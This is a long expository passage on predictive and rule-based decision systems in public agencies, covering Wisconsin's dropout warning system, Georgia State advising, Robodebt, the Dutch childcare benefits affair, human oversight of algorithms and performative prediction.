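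Agencies still mostly rank by risk, partly because the alternative is hard to estimate. Nobody sees both $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ for the same pupil, so to estimate the difference, a school needs comparable pupils who did and did not get tutoring, preferably chosen by lottery. Ordinary records often don't provide such a comparison, because staff choose whom to help for reasons they never write down. Past help also distorts estimates of risk. If tutoring rescued many pupils with poor marks, a model trained on the records will underestimate how risky poor marks are without tutoring.

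Some agencies also want to help the worst-off first, even where the help does less good. Liu and colleagues consider this legitimate but want agencies to state it openly. Ranking by effect also doesn't guarantee that people get more effective help. They cite a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received software that suggested the most effective employment programme for each jobseeker, but largely ignored it.

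More broadly, they propose treating the introduction of a predictive model as an intervention and judging it by what happens to people afterwards. One reason is that the same score can lead to very different actions. American courts use the predicted chance that a defendant will miss a court date when deciding on both detention and "supervised release". In Cook County, which includes Chicago, supervised release means electronic monitoring, whereas a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. An accuracy figure for the prediction applies equally to both places, so it can't show which programme gets more people to court.

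Judging a model by its results also requires comparing it with what the agency would otherwise have done. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this alternative, which is usually a set of written priority categories or an official's own judgement.

### Wisconsin's early warning system

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. At the start of each school year, the state's education department estimated how likely each pupil in grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages 10 to 14) was to graduate from high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the pupil and their school. It then labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk. Counsellors could look up the labels on a website and mainly used them to decide which new high-school pupils to attend to first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues,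 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of its data.

The system sorted pupils well. Of about 215,000 pupils with scores from grade 8, nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. Given one randomly chosen graduate and one non-graduate, the system gave the graduate the better score 80% of the time. Its predicted probabilities of graduation were too low, but this does little harm when schools only need to rank pupils. However, the ranking treated pupils with the same risk differently by race. Among pupils who graduated at a rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and other pupils closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first, although the risk was the same.

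To find out whether the labels helped anyone, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just either side of a cut-off. The system added a small margin to each score and labelled the pupil high-risk if the result was below 0.785. Pupils just below and just above this line are practically identical apart from the label. If the label leads schools to give effective help, pupils just below the line should graduate more often than those just above it.

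The 1,888 pupils close enough to the line were all in districts whose staff logged on at least once a year. The estimated jump was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from -2 to 11.6. At the line between low and moderate risk, it was 2.2 points, with an interval from -2.7 to 7.1. An improvement of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no improvement.

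The method measures only the effect of the label on pupils near the line, so this result doesn't show that the system failed. Pupils at much higher risk may have gained more or less. If counsellors looked at the scores and ignored the labels, there would be no jump at the line even if the scores were helping. Still, the state had run the system for a decade without good evidence that it kept any pupils in school.

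One likely reason is that no particular action went with the label. A school might respond with counselling, tutoring or nothing. García Mathewson, in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (2023), writes that an investigation by the news organisation The Markup found that school staff were not properly trained to act on the labels and that some pupils considered them stigmatising.

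### Aiming at schools

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained two models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on another 40,000. The first model used all the available data, while the second used only facts about the school and district, such as the number of pupils in the year group, average maths scores and the area's median income. The system had labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk, so they compared the 11% that each model rated most at risk. The graduation rate was 61% in the first model's group and 68% in the second's.

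They argue that the difference doesn't matter if the help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by the same five percentage points. Both groups then gain the same number of extra graduates, provided nobody was almost certain to graduate anyway.

A lot depends on that assumption. The invented school's tutoring kept one in five would-be leavers, so it did more good in a group with more leavers. In Wisconsin, 1,000 pupils from the individual list include 390 leavers, and 1,000 from the school-based list include 320. If the help there works like the tutoring, it keeps 78 leavers from the first group and 64 from the second. But pupils on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, so they were closer to graduating and may respond better to help. A study of the help itself could settle this by measuring how pupils on each list respond, which a comparison of the two models'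 accuracy can't show.

The second argument for aiming at schools is stronger, because it concerns what kinds of help are possible. A department can use a list of pupils to offer tutoring and counselling. With a list of schools, it can provide those through the schools and also pay for smaller classes and better buildings, which nobody can give to one pupil at a time. Wisconsin has more than 500 high schools, and five of them account for 10% of all its dropouts. A department that looks at those five schools is more likely to ask what is wrong with them.

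School-based targeting gives everyone in a district much the same score, so it overlooks struggling pupils in good districts. About 10% of the pupils in the test were outside the school-based high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The method also works as well as it does because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming it would work in a place like New York City.

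Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. It told district administrators it was pausing the system to explore data tools that "meet the current needs of school staff".

### Better forecasts or more places

An agency with money to spend can improve its forecasts or help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two in a mathematical model. A share $\beta$ of the population is badly off. The agency can screen a share $\alpha$, meaning that staff look into those people's cases and offer support, and it picks the people with the worst predicted outcomes. The value $V$ of the programme is the share of the badly off whom it reaches. If outcomes and errors follow bell curves,

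$$V = \frac{\Phi_2\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),\, \Phi^{-1}(\beta);\, \sqrt{R^2}\,\big)}{\beta}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a cut-off on the standard bell curve. $\Phi_2$ is the probability that a person falls below both the predicted and the real cut-off when the correlation between prediction and outcome is $\sqrt{R^2}$.

Suppose that 20% of people are badly off, the agency can screen 20%, and its forecasts have an $R^2$ of 0.25. The formula gives a $V$ of about 44%. Raising $R^2$ to 0.35 increases this to 49%, while screening 30% of the population increases it to 58%. Screening more people therefore raises $V$ about two and a half times as much as improving the forecast, a figure Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the prediction-access ratio. The agency should screen more people unless doing so costs more than two and a half times as much as improving the forecast.

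Improving prediction helps more than adding places in two situations. The first is when the existing forecast is almost worthless and the agency already has a reasonable number of places, because even a little information is then much better than choosing at random. The second is when the forecast is nearly perfect and there are about as many places as people in need, so few mistakes remain. Between these extremes, with an $R^2$ from 0.15 to 0.85 and no more places than people in need, a small increase in places reaches at least as many people as an equal increase in $R^2$. When places are very scarce, adding places reaches far more people than improving prediction does. An agency with places for 1% of the population when 20% need help will miss 95% of those in need, even with a perfect forecast.

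Most forecasts of life outcomes fall in the middle range or just below it. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested their conclusions on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of these jobseekers' spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. Their model predicted how long people would stay unemployed with an $R^2$ of 0.15. An office that screened the 10% of jobseekers predicted to stay unemployed longest would find 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% would find 56%. To find three-quarters of them, the office would need to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. With a much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper, it would find only 1% to 8% fewer of the long-term unemployed.

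The forecast may still cost less than hiring more caseworkers, because an agency can use one model in every office but must pay each extra caseworker every year. The mathematics also does not account for whether the help works. It assumes that reaching a badly off person is worth something and that screening anyone else does no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of job training but not for a fraud investigation.

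While a school waits for better forecasts, many of the pupils most at risk can also leave. Suppose ten pupils in a class of 100 each have a 50% chance of leaving each year, and the other 90 have a 5% chance. After watching them for two years, the school will be much surer who the ten are, but on average seven or eight of them will have gone. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*. More observations improve each individual prediction, but the ranking of those who remain can get worse because the people who are easiest to spot leave first. Helping early works better when risks are very unequal or the budget is large. This result comes from a model in which each person's risk stays fixed, not from a real programme. But it gives Wisconsin another reason to consider school-based targeting, since facts about a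 school are available on a child's first day there.

### The Georgia State trial

The best evidence that alerts can lead to effective help comes from Georgia State University. In a randomised trial that began in 2016, some first-year students got an adviser who planned their degree with them, received alerts when they went off track, and contacted them without waiting to be asked. After six years, 68% of these students had graduated, compared with 61% of those who got the usual advice. According to Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, the trial's official evaluation, the gain came from Black students, whose graduation rate rose from 55% to 70%. Other students' rates hardly changed. The alerts did not use race. Black students had about 10% more contact with the advisers, but that probably explains only part of such a large difference.

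Georgia State was one of 11 universities in the trial. Across all 10,037 students, the programme had no effect, and 70% of students graduated in both groups. Arnold Ventures' *Long term follow up of a randomized controlled trial*, a short review by one of the trial's funders, describes the study as well conducted and reports the same result. Even if the programme did nothing anywhere, there would be roughly an 18% probability that at least one of the 11 sites would show a result at least as statistically striking as Georgia State's by chance.

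But Georgia State had developed the programme, and it was the only university to continue it beyond the third year. Its trial advisers were their students' only academic advisers. At eight of the others, students also had a departmental adviser and often preferred to see them. Some universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme, and others had systems that left advisers to search the data themselves. Six lost advisers or other staff, which pushed caseloads well above the planned 150 students. These differences make a real effect at Georgia State quite believable, but they also suggest that another university couldn't get the same effect just by buying the software.

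The trial tested the whole package, and at Georgia State the comparison group also had advisers who used data and contacted students first, but less intensively. So the seven points mostly measure the effect of more advising, not what the alerts added. The university had already cut the number of students per adviser from 700 to 300, and the trial cut it to about 150. In Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' terms, Georgia State increased its capacity and left prediction largely unchanged.

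Its advisers could also respond to an alert in many ways. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied the records of 5,269 meetings that the five trial advisers held over four years. The advisers logged their actions from a list of 20, such as correcting a timetable, sending the student to an instructor or dealing with a financial problem. Each item covered many different responses. An adviser looked for classes close to one another for a student whose health made walking difficult. One student who was uncomfortable in a maths course was advised to withdraw and take it in the summer. Another needed more credits for the autumn but wanted a break from maths, and the adviser firmly encouraged the student to take a maths class anyway to help keep the degree on schedule.

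Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' actions plausibly drew on facts the algorithm didn't have. They paired students with nearly identical records on arrival and checked whether the advisers' actions were still linked to later grades or re-enrolment. Five of the 20 types of action were, and these made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the analysis. The estimate is probably too high, because a student who asks for help with next term's timetable was likely to come back anyway, and a live alert system would have new grades that the test left out. The advisers' notes are more convincing than the statistics, since they record circumstances that a university database wouldn't normally hold, such as a student's lack of a permanent home.

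Georgia State also offers financial help, which advice can't replace. It monitors students' accounts and automatically pays up to $2,500 of an unpaid balance so that the student can stay enrolled. Ithaka S+R evaluated these grants and concluded that recipients finished their degrees sooner and took on less debt. An unpaid bill is in one respect a better trigger for help than a high risk score, because anyone who sees the bill also knows how to fix the problem.

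## Cases that fixed rules do not foresee, and what human reviewers can do

Georgia State's advisers could discover that a student flagged by an alert was ill or had no permanent home, and change their advice accordingly. Software that applies fixed rules can respond only to the facts its designers chose to record. Designers can keep adding facts and rules, but legal philosophers have long argued that no list of rules will handle every case sensibly. Many agencies therefore rely on people to handle the exceptions, either by working alongside the software or by reviewing its decisions afterwards.

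### No vehicles in the park

Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law at Oxford, used this example in a 1958 article and developed the argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The ban plainly covers a family car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. The word "vehicle" has a core of clear cases, but fluent speakers can disagree about cases outside it. Hart called this feature of general words their open texture.

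The town could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. That would allow bicycles into the park, but it would also allow a horse and cart and exclude a woman in an electric wheelchair. An exception for wheelchairs would admit her but still exclude someone on a mobility scooter. Hart gave two reasons why such repairs never end. The people who write a rule can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. Until a child brings a toy car to the park, the town has had no occasion to choose between peace for some visitors and fun for others, so more information about toy cars won't show which it prefers.

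The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied in 1958 that even clear cases can be difficult. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but the town probably did not have memorials in mind when it banned vehicles from the park. A program that compares objects with a definition would correctly classify the truck as a vehicle and refuse it, without indicating that the case was unusual.

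In a trivial sense a program can settle every case, because its last line can be "otherwise, refuse". Hart's argument is about whether the answer serves the purpose of the rule. He didn't think rules were useless, since most cases fall within the core. The city that helps households earning less than 1,500 with their rent can decide nearly all its claims by comparing numbers. It gets into difficulty with a taxi driver who takes 1,600 in fares and spends 300 on fuel, if nobody has decided what "earns" means for the self-employed. (Meehl's professor with the broken leg causes the same difficulty for a table of predictions.)

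### Who fills the gaps

Without software, officials deal with such cases as they come up. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky called police officers, teachers and welfare workers "street-level bureaucrats" and argued that their decisions and routines effectively become the public policies they carry out. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) gives the example of police officers who ignore drivers just over the speed limit, and so raise the limit in practice.

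This freedom to depart from the standard answer is called discretion, and officials often have to use it. Zacka (2018), who did eight months of fieldwork in an American anti-poverty agency, describes instructions that are vague, ambiguous and conflicting. A caseworker who must be both quick and thorough has to decide which matters more for each client. Lipsky did not think the results were always good. Some of the routines he described are only ways of coping with uncertainty and too much work.

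Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that computers were moving discretion to different people. They studied the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials at first judged files individually, then filled in screens that guided them through each decision. Eventually computers handled most cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff answered questions, dealt with objections or worked on the system itself.

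The people who turn the law into code now make the important choices. For instance, a system designer decides whether a student who sleeps at her parents' house three nights a week lives away from home. The designer decides this once for all students, without meeting any of them, and parliament may never learn that there was a choice to make.

Alkhatib and Bernstein add that an official who meets a new kind of case can reconsider what the policy is for and adjust the boundary between yes and no before deciding, whereas a trained program applies the boundary it already has. Its developers can adjust that boundary only after someone has noticed a bad decision and supplied a correction.

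Facebook's ban on nudity is one example. After mothers protested in 2008, the company allowed pictures of breastfeeding, and its moderators had to decide whether a picture still counted if the baby wasn't feeding. They argued about the reasons for each option before settling on a rule. The image-recognition software that came later removed pictures according to whatever boundary it had learned in training.

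A designer could have the software pass doubtful cases to a person. But Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that a program may classify an unfamiliar case with high but unwarranted confidence. If it did so with Fuller's truck, the case would never reach the person. The comparison also makes officials look somewhat better than they are, because someone with forty files to finish by evening may not reconsider anything.

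### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed officials from a process that had depended on them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and the legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview at length. Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight. For years before the scheme, the Department of Human Services had compared the earnings people reported with the yearly totals employers sent to the tax office. Each year it picked the roughly 20,000 files that looked most like overpayments, and an officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact figures.

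Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three tax years and wanted to conduct most of them online without staff. A person whose totals didn't match had to explain the difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't prove otherwise, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then recalculated the benefit from this average and treated anything paid above the new amount as a debt. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission called this rule-based system "extremely rigid" because it would keep applying its rules until a person changed them.

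An invented case shows the error. A woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefit for the other 13. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefit. Her employer reports 26,000 dollars for the year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights. The full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200 in that fortnight.

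| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income | Benefit she received | Benefit due on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | not checked |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 200 |

She owes nothing, but the software calculates that she was overpaid 400 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, for a debt of 5,200 dollars. The scheme's 10% penalty raises that to 5,720 dollars.

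In general, let $y_t$ be a person's real income in fortnight $t$, $Y$ the total for the year, and $B(y)$ the benefit due on an income of $y$. If $T$ is the set of fortnights in which an honest claimant received benefit, averaging produces a false debt of

$$D = \sum_{t \in T}\Big[B(y_t) - B\Big(\frac{Y}{26}\Big)\Big]$$

This is zero for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but large for people who worked for part of the year and needed help for the rest, which is what the benefit is for. An expert report for the commission, summarised on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy, singles out students as badly affected because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The software would have got the woman's case right if her employer had entered the exact dates of her job, but employers only had to give the financial year.

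The woman could have cleared the debt with payslips, but the department was asking about periods up to five years earlier, and its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Many letters went to old addresses. Other people logged on, confirmed the yearly total because it was correct, and received a debt as a result. By late January 2017, the department had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process. The commission says, in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, that a 2015 pilot had already implied that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably wrong.

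Open texture doesn't explain Robodebt, because the law already dealt with uneven earnings, which are common among people on benefits, by requiring the actual income for each fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with this requirement. The proposal that reached the cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services who were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

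The loss of the officials still mattered, because under the old process an officer would have seen the dates on the woman's payslips and closed the file. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. But people did review some of the debts, and some reviewers got it right. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set debts aside because an average can't prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The department fixed those debts, did not appeal, and continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants couldn't easily find out about them.

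Two court cases and an opinion from the Solicitor-General forced the government to stop in November 2019. According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It has since refunded the money and cancelled the unpaid debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government also paid about $112 million under an earlier settlement and will pay another $475 million in compensation. The new settlement covers some relatives of people whose deaths were connected with a debt. The original budget measure, of which Robodebt was the main part, was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

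### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. A month earlier, the parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) had blamed the tax office and ministers, but also parliament for the law it had passed and the administrative courts for upholding harsh decisions. The algorithm was responsible for only part of the harm, although the affair has become a standard example of a harmful algorithm.

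The size of the debts came from an all-or-nothing rule. Parents received an advance towards their childcare costs and had to pay a share themselves. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her whole share, the tax office demanded the entire benefit back. Suppose a family had costs of 10,000 euros, a benefit of 9,000 and a share of 1,000, of which the parents could prove they had paid 600. Under a proportional rule, they would be entitled to 90% of the 9,600 euros they could account for, which is 8,640, and would have to repay 360. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to repay all 9,000. The tax office believed the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, when it reversed its position.

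A risk model helped the tax office choose whom to check by scoring applications, and officials examined those with high scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials received no explanation of why a score was high. The model therefore distributed the burden unfairly, but it did not set the amounts, so a parent chosen at random would have faced the same demand for 9,000 euros.

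The tax office also suspected people without using a model. In the case that first drew attention to the affair, a fraud team had doubts about a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of some 300 families who used it. The National Ombudsman investigated 232 of these families' cases in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017). He criticised the office for stopping payments without first looking properly at each family's situation, and for taking far too long over their objections. In March 2017 one of the office's lawyers, Sandra Palmen, had advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

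Removing the model would have kept some parents from being selected unfairly, but it would have left the rule in place. A proportional rule would have prevented most of the ruinous debts, even with a biased model. If the office had taken objections seriously, it would probably have discovered both faults years earlier. In both the Netherlands and Australia, people inside and outside the agency saw what was wrong, but they couldn't change the rule or those who could didn't listen.

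### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Human review helps only if reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Psychologists have found that people sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, as some airline pilots do when they rely on a cockpit display and stop checking their other instruments. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a program after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment.

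A computer fault in Allegheny County let researchers see which of these happens in practice. Under the first version of the county's screening tool, call staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated if its score for removal was 18 or more. For some time after the launch, faulty database queries fed wrong values, often zeros, into the model, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been and compared decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

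The tool changed which reports staff investigated, though they investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction. Among reports that should have had a removal score of at least 18, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But staff did not follow the scores blindly. They investigated almost 60% of reports whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30% of other reports with the same displayed score. Staff were as likely to investigate a child who belonged in the top category even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct.

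Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool placed in the top category, and 57% of those that the fault had wrongly put there. Below that category, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff noticed exaggerated scores.

This is good evidence from real decisions, and no ethics board would have let researchers corrupt scores deliberately to get it. But a "mistake" here means a score that differs from the one the model should have given. Staff could open the same county records the model used, so they could see a history of earlier reports where the model had received a zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, and they wonder whether people who start work with the tool already in place will do as well. We can't tell from the study whether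 staff can correct for a flaw in the design, such as predicting removal instead of maltreatment, because that flaw affects every score and leaves no contradiction in the file.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested deference to algorithms more directly in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants read about several teachers and decided whose contract a school should not renew. They saw a predicted performance score for each teacher, attributed to an algorithm in some versions and to a human expert in others, along with other evidence that pointed a different way. In the first experiment, 605 members of the public were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

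The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result. More worryingly, participants were also more willing to act on a low score when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority, whether the score came from a program or a person. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment neither showed special deference to the algorithm nor used its advice selectively in this way. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare benefits affair, widely reported at the time, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

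These results count against the idea that officials are especially deferential to computers. They do not show that officials scrutinise scores well, because someone can defer too much to algorithms and experts alike. A hypothetical choice among a few teachers is also far easier to think about than the two-hundredth file of the month. Staff who receive too many alarms soon have reason to stop reading them. Liu and colleagues mention a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that raised alarms for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

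A randomised trial in child protection is more encouraging. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills (2022) studied a Colorado county where teams deciding which reports of maltreatment to investigate had a risk score for some reports but not others. Children whose reports came with scores later had fewer hospital visits for injuries. The teams did not simply follow the score, and their notes indicate that having it may have freed them to discuss other parts of the report. Evidence from one county is limited, but the trial measured harm to children, which studies of agreement between people and software do not.

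Review also takes work that agencies tend to overlook. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), based on two years of observation at one agency, describes caseworkers who must collect information for the algorithms and then do extra "repair work" when the systems function badly. The paper reports that this made decisions less consistent, although some agencies bought the software to make them more consistent.

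### Oversight on paper

Many governments require a person to oversee decisions that involve an algorithm, and some give people a legal right to human review. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the software, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the great majority of research shows people can't reliably provide the protection these policies promise. He also argues that the policies do harm by making bad algorithms seem safe to adopt. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the managers who bought the software can blame the official who approved the decision.

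The Allegheny study is an exception to Green's first claim, but a fairly narrow one. The county's staff had the original records, experience of deciding without a score, and permission to disagree. A policy that only requires a human decision guarantees none of these. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that there is evidence the proposed oversight works, before using either. That seems right, though few agencies could produce such evidence today, and officials who work without software would also struggle to meet the same standard.

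Robodebt supports his argument about appearances. As the online system failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff, so many people were soon involved in the process. But a whistleblower quoted in the commission's report said that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided, and an officer who sees only an average can't discover that it is wrong. Hatipoğlu argues more generally that review may come too late once a system has fixed the categories and shifted the burden of proof. For example, a claimant who has to disprove a debt from five years ago is at a disadvantage before any reviewer opens the file.

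### The case for fixed rules

Agencies should still use fixed rules for some decisions, because such rules let people work out in advance where they stand. A household earning 1,400 can look up the city's limit, see that it qualifies and sign a lease, which it couldn't safely do if the answer depended on which official handled its case. Hart himself thought that societies need rules that ordinary people can apply to themselves without asking an official for a fresh judgement each time.

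Rules also treat like cases alike and restrain prejudice. An official who can make exceptions for good reasons can also make them for bad ones, and the applicant usually can't tell which. Alkhatib and Bernstein admire how good officials handle new cases, but they acknowledge that judges may dismiss cases against White people more often. They also note that a teacher who waives entry requirements for any student who asks will favour men, because women are less likely to ask.

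Letting people override software gives prejudice another way to affect decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges followed the recommendations more often in Whiter counties, and overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the share of reports that staff investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children. Discretion doesn't always widen such gaps, but an agency can't tell whether it does without tracking overrides.

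Another advantage of fixed rules is that a wrong rule is wrong in the same way for everybody, so one ruling can correct all the cases. The Australian government treated averages as proof of debt, and because it applied the rule uniformly, the error reached 433,000 people. Once the government accepted that averages could not prove a debt, that same uniformity meant it could find the debts that rested on them and refund the money. If several hundred officials had made similar mistakes by judgement, someone would have had to reopen every file and reconstruct each official's reasoning.

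The best arrangement is probably a fixed rule for ordinary cases, with someone authorized to make exceptions and a record of each one. In 2020 the Netherlands added a hardship clause to its benefits law, which lets the tax office depart from the rule when the result would be grossly unfair. Such a clause protects only the people who get an official to apply it to them, unless the agency also learns from the exceptions. To help agencies learn from individual cases, the Royal Commission recommended that Australia publish first-level tribunal decisions on social security that involve significant points of law, and bring them to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended better ways for front-line staff to report problems, and a duty on managers to respond. Under those arrangements, the first person to show that an average income did not prove a debt could have helped the next 400,000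 people.

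## What happens after a system is put to use

An agency can learn from tribunal rulings that one of its rules is wrong. Developers of a predictive decision system usually correct it by retraining, which means refitting its formula to the outcomes recorded since launch. Retraining works well if the system only observes those outcomes. But its scores also lead to loans, patrols and treatments, which affect what happens to people, what anyone records about them and how they behave.

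### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce predictions that influence their own outcomes. A prediction can also make itself less accurate. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and make it busy. Wang and colleagues give a more serious example from the courts, where setting higher bail because of predicted reoffending can itself make reoffending more likely.

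Machine learning normally assumes a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the pattern of records and outcomes in a population. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the pattern that results when an agency uses the model with settings $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the penalty for that model's error on a case $z$, its average penalty in use, or performative risk, is

$$PR(\theta) = E_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

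A model is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produced:

$$\theta_{S} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{S})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Retraining a stable model therefore gives the same model again.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to an invented bank where half the applicants look risky and half look safe. If the bank charged everyone the same rate, 70% of the risky-looking group and 30% of the safe-looking group would default. Setting rates by the forecasts pushes each group's default rate further from 50% than it would be under uniform pricing, by a fifth of the gap between the forecast and 50%. A model trained on old records predicts 70% for the risky-looking group, and 74% default. The retrained model predicts 74%,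 and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the default rate both settle at 75%. The model is now stable and its forecasts are exactly right, so the bank has no sign that they caused five extra defaults per 100 risky-looking customers.

The stable model has an average squared error of 0.1875. A model that predicts default rates of 83% for one group and 17% for the other has an error of 0.1833, although the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its exaggerated predictions cause more of the risky-looking applicants to default and fewer of the safe-looking ones, which makes both groups easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means predicting better under present conditions. The optimal model here is best only at forecasting, and it does the most harm to people who look risky. An agency that cares about defaults would have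 to include them in the penalty.

Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining converges on a stable model. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the data move when the model changes, $\beta$ how strongly the slope of the penalty responds to the data, and $\gamma$ how sharply the penalty curves. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, each round shrinks the distance to the stable model, multiplying it by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. The stable model may still be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a case in which retraining converges on the model with the highest performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes variants of retraining that limit the jumps between rounds or try to protect underrepresented groups.

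Agencies that act at a threshold don't meet the condition, because a tiny change in a score can change what happens to someone. Suppose a school tutors any group whose predicted dropout risk is above 30%, and one group has a risk of 40% without tutoring and 20% with it. The first model predicts 40%, so the school tutors the group and 20% drop out. The retrained model predicts 20%, so the school stops the tutoring and 40% drop out. If the school retrains on each year's results, it will alternate between tutoring and not tutoring indefinitely. In the years when the tutoring works, the model will appear to have predicted twice as many dropouts as there were.

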